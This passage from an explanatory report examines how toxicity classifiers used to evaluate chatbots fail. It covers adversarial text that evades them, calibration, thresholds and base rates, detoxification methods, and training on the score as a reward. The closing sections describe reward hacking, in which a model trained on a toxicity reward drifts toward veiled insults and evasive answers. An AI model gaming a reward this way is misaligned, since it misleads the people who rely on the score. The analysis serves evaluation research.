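| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.4% | 5,116 (69.1%) | 0.20% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.0% | 4,496 (60.8%) | 0.09% |

Accuracy fell from 78–86% to below 1%, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured the second figure only on texts where the attack had worked, so it had to be close to zero. The share of attacks that worked is more informative. About two thirds of the attacks on the RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw failed.

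Most of the successful attacks on the Jigsaw models also caused harmless texts to be labelled toxic, rather than helping toxic texts evade detection. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts were toxic, so at least 4,443 of the 5,026 successful attacks on BERT and 1,832 of the 2,415 on RoBERTa must have been of this kind. The RoBERTa model trained on ToxiGen provides better evidence of missed abuse, because about 45% of the texts in its successful attacks were toxic.

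### What the attention heads show

To find out why the attacks worked, Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked at attention heads. An attention head is a small part of a layer that determines, for each token, which other tokens to draw information from. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the study each have 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. The researchers switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero, then measured how the classifier's errors changed.

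Switching off one head in the seventh layer of the RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw lowered accuracy on ordinary texts from 79.9% to 68.3%, but raised accuracy on the successfully altered texts by 70.4 percentage points. In the BERT model trained on Jigsaw, switching off one head raised accuracy on the altered texts by 50.5 points. In the ToxiGen models, the largest gain from switching off a single head was only about 24 points, and no head mattered much for ordinary texts. Switching off the heads found on one half of the altered texts worked almost equally well on the other half, so the result does not depend on the particular examples.

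This suggests that a model trained on Jigsaw's comments relies heavily on one small part of the network to make its decisions. Furniturewala and Zubiaga link this to the two datasets' vocabulary, since individual words predict the Jigsaw labels better than the ToxiGen ones. Their explanation fits the evidence that classifiers learn word shortcuts, although the experiment did not test which words the heads respond to. Detoxify's unbiased model also combines RoBERTa with data from the 2019 competition, so it would be a good model to analyze next in the same way.

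Switching off these heads does not make a Jigsaw model better at catching disguised abuse. Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with two heads switched off, using different shares of toxic text. These were the results for RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw:

| Toxic share of the test texts | Accuracy gained on altered texts | Accuracy lost on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 points | 1.7 points |
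| 50% | 48.6 points | 19.5 points |
| 90% | 9.9 points | 36.9 points |

Both columns change almost linearly. Extrapolating to a set of only toxic texts gives a gain of about zero on altered texts and a loss of about 41 points on ordinary ones. The two heads apparently push scores up. Switching them off corrects the labels of harmless texts that the attack had made the classifier label as toxic, but it barely helps with toxic texts that the attack had disguised, and it makes the classifier miss many more undisguised ones. The same calculation also gives a gain of about zero for BERT trained on Jigsaw, but a gain of about 40 points for RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen, so the method does recover some missed abuse there.

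### Retraining and spelling correction

Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs designed to fool it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried two versions, one of which slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word in the direction that increases the classifier's error most. The other adds altered texts that had fooled a classifier to the training data, one for every three ordinary texts. Before retraining, all four models classified at most 0.2% of the altered texts correctly.

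| Classifier | Ordinary texts, before retraining | Ordinary texts, after shifted numbers | Ordinary texts, after added texts | Altered texts, after shifted numbers | Altered texts, after added texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% | 95.0% | 88.7% | 42.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% | 94.9% | 83.6% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 35.0% | 45.3% |
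| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 38.7% | 58.9% |

On ToxiGen, adding altered texts worked best and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary texts. On Jigsaw, it reduced that accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Only 7.9% of the ordinary Jigsaw texts are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would score 92.1%, better than either model after this retraining. Shifting the numbers avoided this loss, but the gains were unstable. After one more pass through the training data, BERT fell from 42.7% to 10.9% and RoBERTa from 69.0% to 12.4%.

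Retraining also protects mainly against the alterations in the training data. Kang and colleagues trained BERT on comments with repeated letters, and it then classified 83.9% of such comments correctly but no more than 50.8% of comments with any other alteration. Training on missing letters helped more with other alterations, and that model classified 60% to 81% of comments correctly on the other six kinds of altered words. A model trained on all nine kinds together averaged 86.4%. A model trained on one kind after another largely lost what it had learned about the earlier ones and averaged 65.6%. Mixing some earlier examples into the later training raised this to 83.3%.

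Another remedy is text normalisation, which converts unusual spellings to standard ones before scoring. *Perturbations in the Wild* points out that common spelling correctors rely on fixed dictionaries or artificial misspellings, and it found human spellings that get past them because they keep a word's sound rather than its letters. Correction could also create false positives, for example by changing a rare surname into a swear word. An evaluator who normalises text should keep both versions of each text and read those where the classifier's verdict changes.

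Jigsaw instead developed a model without a fixed vocabulary. It reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns during training how to group them. Lees and colleagues tested it on Civil Comments, replacing up to half of the letters with similar-looking characters. All the models got worse as the share of replaced letters rose, but the byte-level model ranked comments better than the others at every level. After retraining on comments with 30% of the letters altered, it recovered completely, to an AUC of 86.0%, while a model with a fixed vocabulary recovered to 84.5%, about 2 points below its score on unaltered comments. Jigsaw put a larger version of the byte-level model into service in December 2021, at first only for ten newly supported languages. Detoxify and the Cardiff offensive model still use fixed vocabularies.

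### Text from a model that is not trying to avoid the classifier

The results for altered text come mostly from people or programs trying to get past a classifier. A chatbot answering ordinary questions does not do this and rarely misspells words, so spelling is unlikely to distort its toxicity score much unless a user asks for odd spelling or for a character who writes that way. Misspellings matter more when an evaluator scores users' text, as in an audit of logged conversations.

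The attack by Furniturewala and Zubiaga is even further from ordinary use, because it needs the classifier's internal numbers. Anyone can download these for Detoxify or the Cardiff model, but a chatbot does not use them when it writes a reply. However, training a model to lower its toxicity score can favour whatever wording the classifier misses. Texts altered to fool one classifier do not always fool another. Furniturewala and Zubiaga passed their altered texts to Llama Guard 2, a much larger safety classifier from Meta, and at most 15% changed its verdict from right to wrong, except among toxic ToxiGen texts, where 31% to 42% did. A second classifier is therefore a useful but unreliable check.

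Implicit hostility is the more serious problem for this evaluator, because it can escape detection without anyone intending it to. A chatbot that has learned not to swear can still produce contemptuous replies in polite language. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) compared Perspective with the majority vote of three of the study's authors on text from chatbot conversations. On the queries, Perspective had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64, so it missed about a third of the toxic ones. Perspective also agreed with the classifier ToxicBert on 96.1% of decisions, but this is weak evidence that either is right, since both may miss the same texts.

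To estimate how much a classifier misses, an evaluator has to read some of the texts it did not flag. Suppose Detoxify flags 50 of 10,000 replies, and a person reads 300 randomly chosen replies from the rest and finds no hostility. The rate of hostile replies among the unflagged ones is then probably below 1%, but that could still mean about 100 missed replies, twice as many as Detoxify flagged. If the person read 3,000 and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 10.

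## How labels and thresholds turn a score into a verdict

To calculate a "toxicity rate" from a classifier's output, an evaluator converts the logits to scores, uses a threshold to turn the scores into flags, and combines the flags for different labels, sentences or samples. A different choice at any of these steps can change the published rate, even when the classifier and the texts stay the same.

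### From logits to scores

The formula that Detoxify uses to convert a logit into a score is the sigmoid. It treats each label separately, so the logit for threat has no effect on the score for insult. The main alternative is softmax, which forces the scores for all labels to add up to 1:

softmax score = e^(logit of this label) / (sum of e^(logit) over all labels)

Softmax suits a classifier whose classes exclude each other and cover every text. The Cardiff offensive model is one, and Cardiff NLP's sample code applies softmax to its two logits. Detoxify needs the sigmoid because a comment can be both obscene and insulting. Most comments also fit none of Detoxify's labels, and softmax cannot give every label a low score.

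The table shows both formulas applied to the same invented logits for a harmless text.

| Label | Logit | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | −6 | 0.002 | 0.70 |
| Severe toxicity | −9 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Obscenity | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| Threat | −9 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Insult | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| Identity attack | −9 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

The text crosses a threshold of 0.5 only because the software wrongly applies softmax. The network's logit for toxicity was very low, but higher than those for the other five labels, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all six logits would leave the softmax scores unchanged but raise the sigmoid score for toxicity from 0.002 to 0.98.

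The same error can hide abuse. If a comment has logits of 5 for toxicity, obscenity and insult and very low logits for the other labels, the sigmoid gives each of the three a score of 0.99. Softmax makes the scores sum to 1, so each of the three gets about 0.33 and none crosses the threshold.

Using the sigmoid on the Cardiff model is also a mistake. Suppose its logits for a text are 3 for offensive and 5.3 for not offensive. Softmax gives the offensive class 0.09, but the sigmoid, which ignores the other class, gives it 0.95.

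This error affected a published copy of Detoxify. Many developers run models through Hugging Face's "pipeline" software, which chooses the formula for them. A forum post, *Problem type if statement seems to be wrong in text_classification.py?*, quotes the code for this choice. The code uses the sigmoid if the model has only one label or if its configuration file declares it a multi-label classifier, and softmax for any other model with several labels. The change history of Unitary's *toxic-bert*, the Hugging Face copy of Detoxify's original model, begins in November 2020. Unitary added the missing declaration on 7 June 2021, in a one-line change titled *fix wrong activation function for multi-label classification*. Anyone who let the pipeline choose during those seven months probably got softmax scores.

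Unitary added the warning that the Hugging Face copies and the library give different results on 6 May 2021, a month before this fix, in *Update README.md*. The user umm-maybe later wrote in *Disclaimer no longer necessary?* that the problem seemed to have gone. That may be true of the formula, but the weights could still differ. Hanu's model card for the Hugging Face copy of the unbiased model lists a competition score of 93.64, while the library's documentation lists 93.74 for the weights the library has used since September 2021. The card may therefore describe the older weights.

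An evaluator can check whether a program wrongly applied softmax to Detoxify's outputs by adding up the scores for one harmless sentence. The total should be almost zero. If it is exactly 1, the program used softmax.

### What a score of 0.5 means

A toxicity classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often texts with those scores are toxic, so that about 70% of the texts it scores 0.7 are toxic. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUC measures.

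Calibration also depends on how common toxic text is. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, which is true of hardly any real collection. If a score of 0.7 was exactly right on that dataset, there would be 7 toxic texts for every 3 harmless ones at that score. In a collection with only 1 toxic text for every 99 harmless ones, the same score would correspond to 7 toxic texts for every 297 harmless ones, so a text scored 0.7 would have about a 2% chance of being toxic.

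The table repeats this calculation for three imaginary classifiers, each perfectly calibrated on its own data, when only 1% of the new texts are toxic. The second share is close to the share of offensive tweets in OLID, which the Cardiff model was trained on, and the third is the toxic share of Civil Comments.

| Toxic share of the data used for calibration | Real chance at a score of 0.5 | Real chance at a score of 0.9 |
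|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 8% |
| 33% | 2% | 15% |
| 8% | 10% | 51% |

A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean the same thing on two classifiers, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Real classifiers are usually less well calibrated than these, and the calculation assumes that the toxic and harmless texts in the new collection each resemble those in the old one. The labels also differ, since the Cardiff model scores offensiveness and Detoxify scores toxicity.

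Hartmann and colleagues point out that a higher Perspective score does not mean that the abuse is more severe or that more annotators would call the text toxic. They want any replacement to report how much people agree, so that users can recognise disputed cases.

To check calibration, an evaluator can group texts by score and have people label a random sample from each group. If only 20 of 100 texts scored near 0.7 are toxic, then a score of 0.7 means about a 20% chance of toxicity for that kind of text. The evaluator can then choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a toxic text is four times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the evaluator should flag any text with more than a 20% chance of being toxic, because at 20% the expected harm from the two errors is equal. Since a score of 0.7 corresponds to that 20% chance, the threshold should be 0.7 rather than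 0.2.

### Flagging a text if any label crosses the threshold

Guardrails AI's check removes a sentence if any of Detoxify's six labels scores above 0.5. This catches abuse that the toxicity label misses, but it also gives a harmless sentence six chances to be flagged. If each label has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. If all six labels make their errors on the same sentences, the combined rate stays at 1%. Detoxify's labels often react to the same words, so the real figure probably lies between the two. It can't be lower than the highest rate among the individual labels.

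Copies of Detoxify's unbiased model can retain its extra outputs, which score whether a comment mentions particular groups. The configuration file of one copy on Hugging Face lists 16 labels, of which seven are kinds of toxicity and nine are groups, such as "muslim", "female" and "black". A program that flags a text when any of the 16 scores is high would flag "My neighbour is Muslim" because the model correctly gave the "muslim" label a high score. The Detoxify library returns only the seven toxicity labels, but an evaluator who uses such a copy has to discard the other nine.

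A separate threshold for each label gives more control than one threshold for all of them. Threats, for example, are so rare that a threshold suited to insults may produce mostly false alarms for threats.

### Long texts

Chatbot answers are often longer than the comments and tweets that these classifiers learned from, and sometimes too long to score in one pass. The configuration files for the Hugging Face copy of Detoxify's original model limit input to 512 tokens, or roughly 350 to 400 English words, so a program has to split longer text or cut off the end. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 85 words, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention. An insult in the last paragraph of a long answer would therefore not have affected the score.

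Length may also change the score of a text that fits within the classifier's input limit. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a language model for Chinese and English, reports that Perspective's score seemed to increase with sentence length. The model's developers therefore scored only the first complete sentence of each output, which makes the comparison between models fairer but ignores the rest of the text. Dixon and colleagues had found that toxic comments on Wikipedia tended to be short, which would lead a classifier to give shorter texts higher scores. The direction of the effect may depend on the classifier and the texts, so an evaluator who compares a terse model with a wordy one needs to check it.

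Splitting a long answer into sentences gets around the limit, but the sentence scores then have to be combined. Guardrails AI's check alters an answer if even one sentence crosses the threshold. If each harmless sentence has an independent 1% chance of crossing it, the check will alter 5% of harmless five-sentence answers and 18% of harmless twenty-sentence answers. In the extreme case where each of the six labels has its own independent 1% chance of error on every sentence, it would alter 70% of the twenty-sentence answers. Taking the maximum score over all sentences has the same problem, so a model can look more toxic simply because it writes more.

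Averaging sentence scores can instead let an answer with an abusive sentence pass. If one abusive sentence scores 0.95 and nineteen harmless ones score 0.01 each, the average is 0.06.

Splitting also removes the context that makes a quotation harmless. In "Some people say that q\*eers are disgusting. They are wrong", the condemnation is in the second sentence, so a classifier that scores the first sentence alone lacks the context that could lower its score. Overlapping passages of several sentences keep more context, but a long answer still has more chances to cross the threshold.

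### When toxic text is rare

Even a classifier with low error rates can be wrong about most of the texts it flags if toxic text is rare enough. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, and that the classifier catches 90% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 toxic replies and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of the flagged replies would be harmless.

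| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are correct, and the other 495 are on harmless replies. The measured toxicity rate is 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate.

The measured rate also understates improvement. If the developer halves the share of toxic replies to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 5.9% to 5.4%. An evaluator who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the overall rate, but still can't tell which individual flags are wrong.

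Reducing false positives raises the share of correct flags far more here than catching the remaining toxic replies does. If the false positive rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, 65% of the flags would be correct. If the classifier instead caught all 100 toxic replies but still flagged 5% of the harmless ones, only 17% of the flags would be correct.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2% of outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scored above 0.5, and calls this unacceptable for most user-facing products. A rate this low is hard to interpret without the classifier's false positive rate on similar text. If that rate were 4%, nearly all the flagged outputs could be harmless. GPT-2 does produce real abuse, so false positives are unlikely to explain the whole result, but the percentage alone cannot rule that out.

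### Twenty-five samples per prompt

The best-known toxicity benchmark for language models, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), makes false positives count for more, because it samples the model repeatedly. It consists of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each cut into a prompt and a continuation. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), its creators took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, so it contains far more toxic text than the web does. An evaluator gives a language model each prompt, generates 25 continuations, and scores them with Perspective. The benchmark has two metrics:

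- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both metrics describe the worst of 25 attempts, which is useful to a developer who wants to know what a user might see. But taking the worst of 25 scores also makes the result more sensitive to the classifier's false positives. Suppose a language model never writes anything toxic, and Perspective wrongly flags 1% of its continuations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 25 continuations of a prompt pass is 0.99²⁵, or 78%. The other 22% of prompts are flagged at least once, so the model gets a toxicity probability of 0.22 despite writing nothing toxic.

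In practice, errors are correlated because continuations of the same prompt share its subject. With an average false positive rate of 1%, at most 22% of prompts will be flagged at least once, and fewer if a few prompts produce nearly all the false positives. But if harmless continuations about one group of people have a false positive rate of 8%, about 88% of the prompts about that group will be flagged at least once.

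*RealToxicityPrompts* found a toxicity probability near or above 0.5 for all five models it tested, even when the prompt was not toxic. This is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is flagged, so if each continuation had the same independent chance of being flagged, a chance of 2.7% would be enough to reach 0.5. One of the models was trained only on Wikipedia, yet its results were similar to the others', and the paper concluded that the prompt strongly influences what a model writes. False positives could also have made the models look more alike, since they raise every model's results, but a false positive rate of 1% would account for less than half of a toxicity probability of 0.5.

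*GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, found a similar pattern and interpreted the scores more boldly. It concludes from Perspective's predicted probability that, even for prompts with low toxicity, most reviewers would very probably judge at least one of the 25 continuations toxic. This treats a score above 0.5 as a majority vote, although Hartmann and colleagues say it is not one.

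Results on this benchmark are comparable only if the evaluators made the same choices. *Aya Model* (2024), on a multilingual language model, notes that both metrics rise with the number of continuations, so the same model will get a lower toxicity probability from 10 samples than from 25. The maximum length of the continuations also varies, from 20 tokens in *Whispering Experts* (2024) to 128 in *GLM-130B*. *Whispering Experts* also replaced Perspective with a classifier that anyone can download, because Google could change Perspective without notice. This makes its results easier to reproduce but harder to compare with earlier ones.

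Toxicity probability was originally the share of prompts with at least one toxic output, but some evaluators use the name for a different quantity. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average score over several outputs. For Google's Gemma 7B with toxic prompts, it reports a toxicity probability of 98.41% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. These cannot both be right under its definitions, because an average cannot be higher than the maximum. The 98.41% may be the original metric.

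### How researchers choose a threshold

Many researchers use a threshold of 0.5 because it is the middle of the scale, while others use a higher one, such as 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues found that studies often do not report their threshold, and that the published guidance on Perspective's thresholds came from tests on particular collections of text.

Biswas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Political Elites in the Attention Economy*, used Detoxify's original model to find uncivil posts by US state legislators in 2020 and 2021. They chose their threshold using labelled examples. Three annotators labelled 300 of the posts, and the majority decided each label. The sample included extra high-scoring posts. Pairs of annotators agreed on between 66% and 85% of the posts. Biswas and colleagues then compared the shares of uncivil posts caught and civil posts wrongly flagged at different thresholds.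 They chose a high threshold, 0.82, so that most of the flagged posts would be uncivil.

The model had an AUC of 0.81 on these posts, compared with 0.986 in the Jigsaw competition. The sample may explain part of the drop, because high-scoring posts are harder to tell apart than randomly selected ones. The drop still shows why an evaluator should not assume that a competition result holds for other texts. Biswas and colleagues chose the threshold and calculated the AUC on the same 300 posts, so they did not test how well 0.82 works on new posts.

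At a threshold of 0.82, Detoxify flagged 24,242 tweets (0.8%) but only 277 of about 442,000 Facebook posts. At 0.1, it flagged about 2,690 Facebook posts, almost ten times as many. The conclusion that uncivil posts were rare on Facebook holds at either threshold, because 2,690 is still only 0.6% of the posts, but any estimate of how many there were depends almost entirely on the threshold.

The choice of threshold can also change which of two chatbots looks more toxic. Suppose one chatbot is often mildly rude, so 4% of its replies score above 0.5 but only 0.2% score above 0.9. For a second chatbot, the figures are 2% and 1.5%. The first looks twice as toxic as the second at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 the second looks more than seven times as toxic as the first.

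*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) tested whether its conclusions depended on the threshold. It rates tweets by members of parliaments from 2017 to 2022 on a scale that starts at 0 for civil. The share of tweets counted as uncivil is 22.4% if they need a rating of at least 1, and 5.1% if they need at least 2. The main differences between parties, such as those linked to populism and to being in government, were similar with either threshold. They also held when Perspective's average toxicity score replaced the ratings, but the increase over time that gives the paper its title did not. The paper attributes this to Perspective's known problems with comparisons over time and between languages. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the main claim without independent support from Perspective.

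Averaging the scores avoids having to choose a threshold. Motte does this in a study of tweets by members of the US Congress from 2017 to 2022, with Perspective's continuous toxicity score as the main measure. As a check, Motte also had a large language model code the tweets under a definition that excludes respectful criticism. An average uses the exact value of every score, but it is hard to interpret. If 1,000 replies average 0.02, they may all have scored 0.02, which doesn't suggest abuse, or ten may have scored 0.99 and the rest 0.01, which suggests that a few were abusive.

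Sometimes no threshold works well. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. An F1 of 0.33 could mean, for example, that Perspective flagged 90% of the uncivil tweets but only 20% of its flags were right, or that both figures were 33%.

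Hartmann and colleagues treat this as evidence that toxicity is the wrong label for political incivility. A politician can be uncivil in political scientists' sense without being rude in Jigsaw's, and a threshold cannot correct scores that measure something else. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, which compared Perspective with human ratings of civility in the news. But F1 also falls when the target texts are rare. The classifier in the 10,000-reply example caught 90% of toxic text with only 5% false positives, yet its F1 is 0.26. An F1 of 0.33 therefore shows that Perspective's flags are a poor substitute for the human labels on these tweets, but it does not show how much of the failure comes from the label and how much from rarity. An AUC for the same tweets would help separate the two because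 it does not depend on how common incivility is.

An evaluator who tries several thresholds before choosing one can unintentionally favour the one that gives the most welcome result. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a paper on removing test questions from training data, shows one way to prevent this. Before looking at any labels, its authors fixed five candidate thresholds from 0.80 to 0.98. They would use the lowest one at which at least 90% of the flags were right on a set of examples reserved for this choice, counting every uncertain case as an error. If no threshold reached 90%, they would report the failure instead of lowering the target. An evaluator could apply the same rule to Detoxify by labelling a few hundred typical texts, choosing the threshold on half of them, and measuring the error rates on the other half.

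## What happens when a model is trained on the score

A developer can use a toxicity score to change a language model's output in three ways. Filtering removes high-scoring documents before training. Steering leaves the trained model unchanged and uses a classifier to push each reply towards low-scoring text as the model writes it. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, using the score as a reward. All three favour low-scoring text, including hostility the classifier misses, and suppress harmless text that it wrongly flags.

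### Filtering the training data

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured how filtering training data affects a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one copy on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a chosen threshold. The last two columns give the toxicity probability from *RealToxicityPrompts*, based on 25 continuations per prompt.

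| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. The strictest filter removed 78% of the collection, so more than 99% of the documents it removed scored below 0.5.

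Filtering reduced the model's general ability. With the strictest filter, it predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Welbl and colleagues mainly measured loss, the average of −ln(*p*) over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A higher loss means a worse prediction. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.90 on documents that Perspective scored 0.5 or more, as intended, but also by 0.17 on documents that it scored below 0.1.

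Filtering hurt the model's performance on some kinds of harmless text more than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering it did worse on actresses. Among sentences about ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on those about Hispanic Americans, and filtering hurt performance on these most. Performance also fell more on tweets in African-American English (AAE) than on tweets in white-aligned English, as one would expect from Perspective's bias against the dialect. AAE made up only 0.07% of C4's documents before filtering, so there was little of it to lose.

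Hartmann and colleagues found that 29 of the 241 papers they reviewed used Perspective to filter training data. They point out that this filtering happens before any model exists, so later training starts from a model that has hardly seen the removed text.

### Steering the model as it writes

The simplest way to steer a model is to generate several continuations and keep the one with the lowest score. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations of each prompt, stopping as soon as one scored below 0.01. They selected continuations with their own BERT classifier so that they could evaluate the results with a separate one, Perspective. On the unfiltered model, toxicity probability fell from 0.87 to 0.31 for toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.05 for the others, a larger drop than the strictest training filter achieved. Using both methods together reduced the probabilities to 0.08 and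 0.01.

Other methods act while the model is generating a reply. PPLM (plug and play language models) trains a small toxicity classifier on the language model's internal activations, then shifts those activations at each step to lower the predicted toxicity. GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller language model trained on non-toxic text.

Although a large loss gap is evidence of bias, steering can heavily bias a model without raising its loss much, so a small gap is not evidence that the model is fair. Welbl and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, a filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε raises the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by at most −ln(ε)/*n*. This is because the filter can't reduce the text's probability below ε times its original value, and the resulting increase in loss is averaged over all *n* tokens.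 A filter that discarded 99% of all texts mentioning women would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text about women by at most 0.046, even though users would soon notice that the model hardly ever mentions women.

### What human raters found in 2021

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations from each model, oversampling those with high scores. At least three of 49 annotators rated each one. The average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score, so detoxification did reduce toxicity.

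The agreement did not hold for texts that still scored high. People found far fewer of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap widened as the methods got stronger. With the strongest methods, most of these continuations were false positives. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

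Base rates partly explain this. Suppose that Perspective flags 80 hostile and 20 harmless texts from a model, and that detoxification removes 90% of the hostile ones but only half of the harmless ones. That leaves 8 hostile and 10 harmless texts flagged. Pushing the score down further then removes more harmless text than hostile text. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions in the score would make the models seem less toxic to people.

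The raters saw almost no decline in how comprehensible, grammatical or consistent the text was, with differences of at most 4%, so an ordinary check of text quality would have missed the uneven losses described above.

Human raters also disagreed with Perspective on dialect. By Perspective's scores, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 for tweet prompts in AAE and 0.14 for those in white-aligned English. The raters gave averages of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

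Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found much larger losses on text by or about minorities. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: further training on only non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. All four relied on labels from Civil Comments, which also supplied the data for Detoxify's unbiased model.

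They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority groups. They also varied the strength of GeDi's steering. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on their white-aligned equivalents, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the ratio grew with the strength of every method they could test this way.

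Xu and colleagues then gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and crowd workers compared the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but three made the text less fluent, and more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's. Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in AAE, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, because annotators had marked too much AAE and too many mentions of minorities as toxic. The move from news comments to tweets explains some of the general decline, and may explain some of the gap between dialects if Civil Comments contains little AAE.

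These results are from 2021 and cover models that only continued a text and had no training in following instructions. The size of the effects may be quite different in a current chatbot, but the cause is in the classifier and its labels, so using a newer language model does not remove it.

### The score as a reward

A model trained by reinforcement learning only to maximize a reward can drift into text that earns a high reward and is otherwise useless. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that was rewarded for asking questions and then asked nothing but questions, at the maximum length, including "where did you say to me?".

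The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which already writes fluent text. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the replies the new model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Jaques and colleagues use the same objective, except that they divide the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty by β.

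For a choice among complete replies, the best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of starting probability × e^(reward/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence between the new model and the formula. Since β ln Z is fixed before training starts, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the new model matches the formula exactly.

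Suppose a user asks about the history of a slur, and the model has three possible replies. The reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, and β is 0.2.

| Reply | Toxicity score | Reward | Starting probability | e^(reward/β) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer that quotes the slur | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% | 1.65 | 1.5% |
| Veiled insult | 0.10 | 0.90 | 20% | 90.0 | 34% |
| Evasive reply | 0.05 | 0.95 | 30% | 115.6 | 65% |

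Training lowers the average toxicity score from 0.49 to 0.08, and the share of replies scoring above 0.5 falls from 50% to 1.5%. But the veiled insult, the only hostile reply of the three, rises from 20% to 34% of replies. The accurate answer almost disappears because the classifier wrongly scores a quotation as abuse.

Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns more reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The model need not intend to deceive, since the 34% follows directly from the formula. Training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e raised to the difference in their scores divided by β, so errors in the score have an exponential effect. The veiled insult scores 0.80 lower than the accurate answer, so its odds relative to that answer increase by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

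Real training only approximates this result, because the model learns from a limited number of samples and can't be rewarded for a reply it never generates.

Some developers reward a raw logit instead of a score. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) does this with the "neutral" logit of a hate speech classifier. A score of the form 1 − toxicity stops at 1, so a reply that already scores 0.01 for toxicity can gain at most 0.01 more. A logit has no upper limit, so the model can keep increasing its reward by raising the neutral logit of text that is already harmless. If the classifier has two classes and uses softmax, the neutral logit can rise without lowering the hate score, provided the hate logit rises by at least as much.

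### Recent experiments and how they were checked

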